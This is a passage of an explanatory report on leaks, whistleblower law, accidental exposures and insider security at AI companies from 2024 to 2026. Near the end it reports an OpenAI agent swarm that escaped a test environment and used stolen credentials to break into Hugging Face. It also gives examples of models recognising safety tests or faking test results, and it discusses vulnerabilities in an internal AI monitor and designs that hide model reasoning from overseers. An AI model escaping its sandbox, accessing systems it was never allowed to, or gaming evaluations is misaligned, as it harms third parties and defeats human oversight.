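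Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. The bill probably would have, if the employee had grounds to think the danger was substantial and specific.

The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and it was still there in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment, which also covered contractors, had not become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

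Other members of Congress have linked whistleblower protection to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which contained both. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a clause that would have restricted state AI laws for three years. In a letter the previous December, published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups strongly supported Grassley's bill but argued that Congress must never trade whistleblower protections for preemption.

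The next version, Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, kept a narrower form of preemption but left out the whistleblower protections, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill would have set up a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an AI incident. Employees could have used it, but the bill would not have stopped their company from firing them for doing so.

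*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three new proposals that were before Congress by early December 2026: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would remain in force. The comparison mentions no whistleblower protections.

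Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and many have promised closer oversight of AI companies. That probably improves the prospects for whistleblower protection, which already had support from both parties. The president, who opposes "robust regulation" of AI, could still veto a bill.

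### Would SB 53 have protected Lemoine or Aschenbrenner?

Both men acted before SB 53 existed, so it cannot help them, but applying it to what they did shows how its conditions work together. The table assumes that Aschenbrenner's account is accurate and that both employers counted as frontier developers.

| Disclosure | Covered employee? | Qualifying danger or violation? | Listed recipient? | Protected by SB 53? |
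|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine tells executives that LaMDA is sentient | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
| Lemoine takes complaints about Google to Congress | Probably not | No | Perhaps | No |
| Lemoine publishes the transcript | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Aschenbrenner sends board members his security memo | Probably | Perhaps | Probably | Perhaps |
| Aschenbrenner sends outside researchers his planning document | Probably | Probably not | No | No |

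The assumption about employers is generous in Google's case. Based on figures in Google's research paper, training LaMDA took roughly 3.6 × 10²³ operations, less than half a percent of the law's threshold. Google has since trained much larger models.

Lemoine would not meet SB 53's other conditions either. Google had borrowed him to test LaMDA for bias, which is safety work in the everyday sense but has little to do with critical safety incidents. He feared that Google was mistreating LaMDA, not that LaMDA would kill people. SB 53 therefore would not have covered him even if he had taken his belief about LaMDA's sentience to California's attorney general.

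The older section 1102.5 might have helped him more, because religious discrimination at work is illegal and the section protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. A court would have had to decide whether a senator's office or a House committee counts as a government agency, and whether he had reasonable cause for the complaint. Neither law would have protected him for publishing the transcript.

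Aschenbrenner's job fits the wording of SB 53 much better, since his team studied how to control very powerful AI systems. OpenAI could have argued that he did long-term research and was not responsible for addressing the risk of actual incidents, but the wording seems broad enough to include him.

The danger he described in the security memo, theft by foreign actors, is harder to fit within the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes how a company stores its models, but he would have needed reasonable cause to think that a stolen model could contribute to a disaster on the scale the law requires, which would have been difficult with the models of 2023. An employee today could qualify more easily, because large developers must describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights. A memo showing that the company was not following its published framework would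 report a violation of SB 53.

Grassley's bill would fit the memo even better, because it would specifically protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", including a lapse that could let a foreign entity steal advanced AI technology. The employee wouldn't need to show that the theft could lead to mass casualties.

The board members were probably permitted recipients. SB 53 doesn't list directors, but "a person with authority over" an employee can naturally be read to include the people who oversee the chief executive. The outside researchers who received the planning document were not permitted recipients under any reading. Even if the document had contained proof of an imminent catastrophe, SB 53 would not have protected Aschenbrenner for sending it to them, though it would have protected him for sending the same proof to the attorney general.

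If he had sued over his dismissal, and a court had found that SB 53 protected the memo and that the memo contributed to his firing, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired him over the planning document alone. That would have been hard if he could have proved that the company told him, as he says it did, that the memo was the deciding factor.

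## 2025 and 2026: secrets exposed by mistake

In 2025 and 2026, xAI and Anthropic exposed confidential material because someone overlooked a file or a setting. These accidents revealed far more than most deliberate leakers have.

### Keys to xAI's private models

In early 2025 a technical employee at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left an API key in public code on GitHub. Programs use an API key much like a password to access a model. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that this key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot. xAI had apparently trained some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

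GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed keys, had sent the employee an automatic alert on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through its bug bounty programme, the usual channel for outsiders who find flaws. The code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. Neither xAI nor the employee replied to KrebsOnSecurity. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who first publicized the exposure, blamed "weak key management and insufficient internal monitoring".

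On 13 July 2025 Marko Elez published another xAI key on GitHub. Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies but was by then a US government employee, in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). According to KrebsOnSecurity's (2025) report on the case, this key opened at least 52 models, one of them only four days old. Elez's code came down soon after Caturegli emailed him, but the key still worked when the story appeared the next day. (The July report also calls the person behind the first exposure a DOGE employee. The May report, which covered that case in detail, says the person worked for xAI.)

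A company can make a leaked key useless by canceling it, which it can't do with leaked weights, so xAI's delays are hard to excuse. Deleting the code from GitHub doesn't stop anyone who has already copied the key from using it.

### Anthropic's unpublished drafts

On 26 March 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that outsiders could read nearly 3,000 unpublished files connected with its blog. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the content management system Anthropic used to publish its website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Two security researchers, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge and Roy Paz of the company LayerX, had found the files separately. Anthropic blocked access that day. It is unclear how long the files had been public.

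Many of the files were discarded banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. In the draft, Anthropic warned that hackers might use such models to find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. Other files described a private retreat for European chief executives, and one image had a title about an employee's parental leave.

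Anthropic blamed "human error" in configuring the system and said its own AI tools were not involved. It described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data or its core systems. The exposure pushed Anthropic to confirm that it was testing Mythos. This spoiled a product launch, but nobody gained access to the model, and the public learned a little sooner about a risk that Anthropic had already planned to announce.

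Anthropic probably didn't leak the draft on purpose, even though the draft was very flattering to Mythos. The other files included information about an employee's parental leave, which a company would have no reason to release to publicize a model. Five days later, Anthropic also exposed something it had much more reason to protect.

### The source code of Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with AI. On 31 March, the security researcher Chaofan Shou announced on X that its latest version exposed the program's entire source code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files.

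Programmers write source code with comments and meaningful names, but before release a tool usually compresses it into a form that a computer can run and people struggle to read. The tool can also produce a source map, which links the compressed version to the original so that developers can trace bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the tool Anthropic used makes a source map by default. Anthropic included the map in the package it sent to npm, a public service from which developers download software. The map pointed to an archive of the original code on Anthropic's cloud storage, and outsiders could download the archive too. The map would have revealed much less if the archive had required a login.

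The newsletter article *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March, so the package was probably public for about a day at most. Programmers copied the code on GitHub more than 40,000 times before Anthropic got it removed.

The code contained the "harness", the software that gives the model tools and instructions and limits what it may do, but no model weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that some of Claude Code's abilities come from this harness, so a competitor could learn from it. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the unreleased features mattered most because they showed rivals where Anthropic was heading. One of these features would let Claude keep working in the background while the user was idle.

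Some programmers thought people were exaggerating the damage. One quoted by InfoQ pointed out that anyone determined enough had always been able to study the compressed code. But the comments and original names saved everyone else a great deal of work, and made it easier for attackers to see how Claude Code defends itself against malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads.

The leaked code included an "Undercover Mode" meant to stop Claude from mentioning Anthropic's internal names when it contributed to public projects.

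Like Meta with LLaMA, Anthropic could not recall the copies. Its copyright complaints led GitHub to disable about 8,100 repositories, and Anthropic soon narrowed its claims to just under a hundred, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. A Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had meanwhile used OpenAI's Codex coding tool to rewrite the core of the program in another language. The creators of this version, Claw-Code, say it contains none of Anthropic's files. If so, Anthropic would find it much harder to suppress than a straight copy, because copyright protects the way a program is written, not the ideas behind it. Claude also reportedly wrote about 90 percent of Claude Code, which raises the same doubt about human authorship as Meta's weights did.

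### Staff apps on Grok Build

Grok Build lets people make small web apps by describing them to an AI. In November 2026 the security firm Claroc reported that it had checked 37,571 published apps and could open about 95 percent of them without logging in. Most were harmless, such as games and calculators, but employees of SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, and its sister company X had made 24 of the open apps. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) lists some of the contents: a new salesperson's training plan with internal system addresses, a sales map with 594 customer accounts, and a confidential advertising proposal to a US federal agency.

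When Claroc published a test app from its own paid account, the option "Anyone with the link" was already selected. Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, attributes this kind of exposure to a flaw in the product. SpaceXSI disagreed. According to the summary in 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), it replied that apps stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts default to "Only you".

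Both may be right, because Claroc was not using an employee's account. But if SpaceXSI is right about its staff, they must have changed the setting themselves. Perhaps they wanted to show an app to colleagues and assumed nobody else would find the address. That would resemble the shortcuts in Posey and Shoss's study. The 24 apps came down after Claroc reported them on 8 and 9 November. It is unclear how long they had been open.

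### How a small mistake becomes a public exposure

The Anthropic cases began with risky software defaults. Unless someone intervened, the publishing system made files public and the build tool created a source map. These defaults are convenient for a company that mostly publishes things, or for a developer looking for a bug, but they also mean that forgetting a step exposes a secret. With the opposite defaults, forgetting a step would cause only a broken link or a complaint from a colleague.

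The next protection should be a second person or an automatic check, since anyone who performs the same task often enough will eventually forget something. Suppose a person makes a serious mistake in one of every 500 releases. A team that releases weekly has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such mistake in a year, and a team that releases daily has a 52 percent chance. An automatic check that catches 95 percent of the mistakes cuts the daily team's chance of letting one through to under 4 percent, without slowing the team much. The real figures for Claude Code are unknown, and a check helps less if whoever designed it overlooked the same thing as the person making the release.

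Once material is exposed, much depends on who finds it first. Pauwels and Paz reviewed Anthropic's drafts for Fortune. Fortune told the company, which was able to close the system at about the time the story came out. Shou announced the source map publicly, and thousands of people had the code within hours. In the first xAI case, GitGuardian found the key quickly, but it warned the employee who had made the mistake rather than the people responsible for fixing it.

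AI is probably making exposures more common and easier to find. Nolan notes that coding tools can search large collections of public files for patterns a person would miss. These tools can also cause exposures. In September 2026, Markovic reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that agents had posted images from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. An employee who lets an agent publish files may never look at them.

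### Inattention, haste or a bad process

Human error caused both of Anthropic's exposures, but that explains little, because anyone can forget to mark a file as private. Telling staff to be more careful would leave the next person open to the same mistake. Making drafts private by default would have prevented most of the damage.

Anthropic's executives stressed different causes for the Claude Code leak. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, blamed "process errors" connected with an "incredibly rapid release cycle", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the team had made a mistake in a manual step that it should have automated better. If haste was the main problem, the obvious remedy is to release less often, but Cherny's remedy of more automation would let the team keep its pace. His explanation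 is more useful, since checking a package for stray files takes very little time. Haste may still explain why nobody had built a good enough check.

Paz suspected that someone had bypassed the normal safeguards, but Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had. If that is true, the employee did not cut corners, but the normal safeguards could let Claude Code's entire source code through. An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source in February 2025, so Anthropic should have expected a repeat. According to InfoQ, the 2026 release was reportedly the third error of this kind.

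The first xAI case looks more like individual inattention, at least to begin with. Programmers often paste a key into a script while testing it and forget to take it out. Software that blocks code containing keys would catch many of these slips, and keys that expire after a few days would limit the harm from the rest. Responsibility for the two months that followed depends on whether the employee read GitGuardian's alert. Ignoring it would have been negligent, but if it went unread in a crowded inbox, xAI was at fault for having no other way of noticing.

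It is hard to estimate how much of the information the labs lose gets out by accident. Posey and Shoss's survey can't settle the question because it relied on employees' reports about themselves. Firms like GitGuardian see many more mistakes, but they sell protection against them and gain if the problem looks large. Some exposures also never become known, since a spy who found Anthropic's drafts or xAI's key would have kept quiet.

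### Mistakes and deliberate disclosures

Anthropic did not publicly blame any employee for the Claude Code release. "It's never an individual's fault," Cherny wrote, "it's the process, the culture, or the infra [infrastructure]", according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. It is unclear whether the company disciplined anyone privately, or what happened to the xAI employee, Elez, or the people who made the 24 apps.

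Aschenbrenner, by contrast, lost his job at OpenAI over a document that, by his account, he had sent to three researchers. Anthropic's mistake made half a million lines of code public, but the much smaller disclosure was punished more severely.

Companies also have good reasons to consider intent. An employee who disclosed a secret because they thought it should be public may disclose another, and automatic checks won't change their mind. Employees who missed a step usually want to fix the mistake, and the company needs to hear from them immediately, before copies spread. If it fires people for honest mistakes, the next employee who makes one may hide the evidence instead of reporting it.

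But Cherny's principle also applies to some deliberate disclosures. If researchers routinely send drafts to outsiders without clear instructions on what to remove, the process is partly at fault when a draft reveals too much. OpenAI could have responded to Aschenbrenner's document by writing a clearer rule, just as Anthropic improved its automation after its own mistake.

Leniency towards accidents gives a deliberate leaker a reason to fake one, for example by leaving a folder open and tipping off a reporter. The company can often check its records, which may show whether the person changed a setting on purpose or contacted whoever found the material beforehand. Those records are rarely public, so outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that a leak was accidental.

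## 2024 to 2026: secrets taken for gain, and tighter control of staff

Employees sometimes take a company's secrets to start a business or to bring something valuable to their next employer. Reporters rarely learn much about such thefts, but once a case reaches court, lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. An indictment or a complaint, however, contains only one side's allegations. A jury convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding of theft. xAI made similar accusations against its former engineer Xuechen Li, but no court appears to have decided whether they are true.

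### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that helps GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

The files described Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), the systems that join thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and the software that distributes work across a data centre. The charges did not mention model weights. Someone with these files would still have had to train a model, but could have learned a lot about building the machines to train it on. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon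 and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

Less than a month after the copying began, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. The job paid about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers. One of its documents referred to Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

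Google did not notice the copying while it was going on. In December 2023 it detected a smaller upload that Ding had made from China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work at Google and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. On 26 December he resigned. Three days later Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Google then searched his past activity and found a year of uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

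The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding that March with four counts of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors later expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. At trial, his lawyer argued that the documents were not trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, as the department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

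### Why the espionage convictions failed

On 20 August 2026, less than seven months after the verdict, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding on the espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage, unlike theft, requires a link to a foreign state. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

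They relied partly on a presentation in which he cited Chinese policies on AI, and on his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. In the application, he wrote that his product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of an international standard. An internal Zhisuan memo also named government agencies and universities as possible customers.

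Chhabria found this insufficient. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

This reading seems right. A start-up seeking public money or public customers will naturally say that its product serves national goals, as would an American founder pitching to the Pentagon. The documents also date from November and December 2023, more than six months after Ding finished most of the copying, so they are weak evidence of what he intended while copying. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which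 does not sound like the work of a foreign intelligence service.

In April 2025, long before the trial, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. That may be fair about the espionage charges, but it is less convincing about the theft charges, since prosecutors would also have had a good case against an engineer who copied 1,000 files while setting up a competing business in Canada.

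On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Restitution repays a victim's losses, so the amount is a poor measure of what the designs would have been worth to a competitor.

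The US government still treats the affair as a national security matter. In October 2026 it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Officials can impose sanctions without proving anything to a jury, so the sanctions don't undermine the acquittal. Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

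His motive is clearer than that of almost anyone else who has taken secrets from an AI company. He copied the files while a start-up was recruiting him, founded a company that needed the same knowledge, and told investors he could supply it. He told Google that he wanted a record of his own work, which might have been believable if he had copied only a few files and had no business on the side.

### xAI's cases against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

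xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he had joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped to train Grok. In the summer of 2025 he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares. On 25 July, the day he received the last of the money, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage of his own. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start in August.

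xAI said the files could save a competitor "billions in R&D dollars" and years of engineering. A company suing over its secrets has every reason to estimate their value generously. The share sale also proves less than xAI implied, because many people who plan to leave a private company would sell shares when they had the chance.

The most serious allegation is that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten document, and again in meetings, with his lawyer present. If so, he will find it hard to deny taking the files. But xAI described the admission using the word "misappropriated", which is a legal conclusion. Li may have written only that he copied files, which would leave open whether they contained trade secrets and what he meant to do with them.

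On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that preserves the situation until a court can hear the evidence fully. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. It also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion. This gave xAI a large say in when he could return to his field, although its accusation had not been proved. The order was due to expire on 7 October unless extended.

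At the hearing, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue an order but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The US Constitution protects people against this, and a careful lawyer would raise the point for an innocent client too. Lin asked both sides for written arguments on the issue. The order was not a finding that Li stole anything, and it is unclear how the case against him later proceeded.

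xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring away staff and encouraging them to bring secrets with them. This case is over. Lin dismissed it in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had instead pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

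xAI tried again with a revised complaint that focused on Li. It argued that OpenAI had wanted information about how xAI developed Grok. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises the ruling. Konduparty (2026) reports OpenAI's position that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets.

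The ruling protects researchers as well as OpenAI. Commercial litigator Sarah Tishler said that a company in xAI's position has to show that its competitor received and used the secrets (Beck Reed Riden, *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*). Suspicious timing and even downloaded files are not enough. If they were, anyone who changed jobs within the industry could expose their new employer to a lawsuit, and companies would become wary of hiring from one another.

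The ruling also leaves a company with little protection once a secret has leaked. If a former employee remembers a training method and mentions it at a new job, the old employer will rarely be able to prove it. Lawsuits work best when somebody copied files, because copying leaves records. Companies therefore have a strong reason to control what staff can access.

### What companies record about their staff

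The indictment of Ding describes in unusual detail how a large AI company watches its staff. Prosecutors included this detail to show that the files qualified as trade secrets, so they had reason to make the company's measures sound thorough.

Google limited access to its most sensitive documents to employees whose jobs involved the subject. It logged employees' network activity, including transfers to personal cloud storage. Employees needed a badge to enter buildings, and only certain employees could enter some floors. Google also compared badge and network records, and its system alerted the security team if someone's badge opened a door in California while their account connected from another country. Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling in China, Iran and North Korea.

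xAI described similar precautions in its complaint, including background checks, security training and encrypted laptops. It also relied heavily on written promises. Departing employees had to certify that they had searched for and returned all company documents, and to let xAI check their personal systems if they had used them for work. Ding and Li both signed a statement of this kind on the way out or shortly before. A signature won't stop a determined thief, but it does make it hard to plead ignorance of the rule, as Aschenbrenner could plausibly do at OpenAI.

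Google's logs were much more useful as evidence than as protection. Google used them to reconstruct a year of uploads in a few days once it had a reason to look, but that was 19 months after the copying began. The uploads probably didn't stand out because Google has many thousands of engineers who move files all day.

Access limits also protected less than they might have. Ding worked mainly on software for GPUs, yet he left with detailed designs for the TPU, a different kind of chip. According to the indictment, his job entitled him to information about the data centres in general, including their hardware. A narrower rule might have kept the chip designs from him without stopping his work, though it could not have protected the material he used every day. According to xAI, Li had access to components across its entire technology. Such broad access is common in a company with 20 engineers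 but hard to justify once the company has grown.

### How investigators trace a leak

When a document leaks to a newspaper or competitor, a company can first check its access records to see who opened the file. If several documents have leaked, investigators can look for people who opened all of them. They may also compare these names with records of printing, uploads or contact with outsiders. A company can also mark each reader's copy differently, as Musk reportedly did at Tesla.

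Each of these methods can point to the wrong person. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and three confidential memos leak. If 200 people opened each memo, and they did so independently, about eight people would have opened all three by chance (1,000 × 0.2³). In practice the overlap would be larger, because some people's jobs require them to read nearly everything. If two different people leaked the memos, the overlap might not include either of them.

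A marked copy identifies only its recipient, as the download link in the LLaMA torrent did. The leaker may be a colleague who saw the document on the recipient's screen.

Even simple records such as badge scans can be false. Google's entry system recorded Ding at his office on three days in December 2023 when he was in China, because a colleague had scanned his badge for him. Google discovered this from camera footage. A similar false record could place an innocent person in the room where a document went missing.

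Another problem with automatic monitoring is that leakers are rare, so even a very good system can flag mostly innocent people. If five of 5,000 employees were leaking, a system that flagged 90 percent of leakers and only 1 percent of everyone else would flag four or five leakers and about 50 innocent people. More than nine in ten of those flagged would have done nothing wrong. The flags would still help in deciding whom to look at more closely, but they would be a terrible basis for dismissing someone.

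A fair investigation requires the employee's explanation and a different kind of evidence from what first raised suspicion. Google asked Ding for his explanation, which became part of the case against him when the logs contradicted it. At-will employment lets most American companies dismiss staff without hearing their explanation.

### The case for restricting access

The best argument for strict control is that a company cannot recall stolen model weights, so it has to prevent the theft. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights covered insiders as well as hackers. An intelligence service could bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own agent hired, and someone who already has permission to use the weights doesn't need to break in. RAND therefore recommended keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and setting up programmes to detect insider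 threats.

Giving fewer people access reduces the risk of theft even if everyone seems trustworthy. With the same 0.1 percent risk per person as in the LLaMA example, cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 would lower the chance of a theft from 63 percent to about 5 percent.

Ding's case supports RAND's argument because he passed as an ordinary employee for a year while copying files, so a company cannot count on noticing an untrustworthy employee. It also weakens the argument, because the judge found that he was not a spy, and his theft looks amateurish. A state-backed thief would presumably be more careful and might never appear in a court record, so a company probably needs more protection against one than the known cases suggest.

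Tighter control can also protect staff. If only six people could open a file that leaks, the company has no reason to suspect its thousands of other employees. Clear rules about who may see which files also make it harder for managers to punish people selectively. The law also encourages tighter control, since California now requires the largest developers to publish how they secure their unreleased weights.

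### The case against

Dangers are easier to notice when many people can see the work. Suppose one team at a lab learns that descriptions of its safety tests have ended up in a model's training data, and another team finds that the model passes those tests unusually well. Neither finding is remarkable by itself, but anyone who heard both would suspect that the model had learned to recognise the tests. If neither team is allowed to see the other's documents, the company could release the model without anyone connecting the two findings.

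The table compares this benefit with the risk of theft. It keeps the 0.1 percent chance of theft per person and assumes that each person who sees the work has a 2 percent chance of spotting a particular danger. Both figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person's chances are independent of everyone else's.

| People with access | Chance that someone steals | Chance that someone spots the danger |
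|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 50 | 5% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |

With these numbers, widening access from 200 people to 1,000 adds a lot of risk for almost no benefit, while cutting it from 200 to 20 loses most of the benefit. The comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because a company doesn't have to apply the same limit to everything. Most people can notice that a model behaves strangely without copying its weights, if they have test results, descriptions of the training data and a way to try the model. A company can restrict access to the weights and chip designs while letting most of its researchers read one another's safety findings.

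Employees who know that the company logs every file they open may also be afraid to gather documents to support a warning, even one to a regulator. Contracts can make this worse. xAI's definition of confidential information included anything non-public that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, which would cover almost any evidence that Grok was unsafe. US trade-secret law makes an exception for people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But employees may not know about the exception, and it doesn't cover dangers that break no law.

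There is little direct evidence of either drawback. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company for wrongful dismissal. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly that xAI neglected safety while developing Grok, and that he was fired in September 2025, just before he was due to present on the subject to its leaders. Even if his allegations are true, Kim was not too afraid to speak. Colleagues who watched what happened could better say whether staff are afraid, but they are also the least likely to talk to a reporter.

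There is better evidence that strict rules can defeat their own purpose, since staff in Hannah and Robertson's study often worked around them. If a lab's approved channels for sharing documents are too slow, some researchers will probably use private accounts. The company can't protect documents there, and an innocent shortcut looks much like what Ding did.

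## September and October 2026: public warnings and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak's and Balesni's jobs had included talking to outsiders about the safety of OpenAI's models. OpenAI concluded that all three had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. The case resembles Aschenbrenner's in 2024, except that this time OpenAI had invited in one of the outside organisations involved.

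### The Hugging Face break-in and the Astra leak

In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task, Chan reported. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate as an outside assessor, meaning an independent organisation that a company gives access to test its models or investigate an incident. METR published a detailed report in late August.

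That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI internally. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), METR reported vulnerabilities in the past version it examined. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the ones affecting its live systems, but METR had not evaluated that claim. Details of those weaknesses could also have helped attackers, so OpenAI had good reason to care how its staff communicated with assessors.

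On 1 September, The Information reported on a technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a design said to improve the model's performance while making its reasoning less visible to people.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If an agent can't get a program to work and writes that it will fake the test result, a person or another program reading the chain of thought can catch it. If the model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, there is less to read. A model's "monitorability" is how well this kind of checking works on it. Before they joined OpenAI, the three researchers had started a position paper on the subject, which was published in July 2025.

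The article revealed a training or design method that rivals might copy and a safety problem that the public had reason to know about. A leaker could have disclosed the problem without describing the method in detail. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak of its designs and began looking for the source.

The company also promised more openness that month. On 12 September, Altman publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Four days later, according to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026), OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models and reported six new incidents. On 22 September, it issued principles for outside assessors. These promises don't necessarily conflict with a search for leakers, since a company that gives more outsiders access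 has more reason to control what information they receive.

### How the dismissals became public

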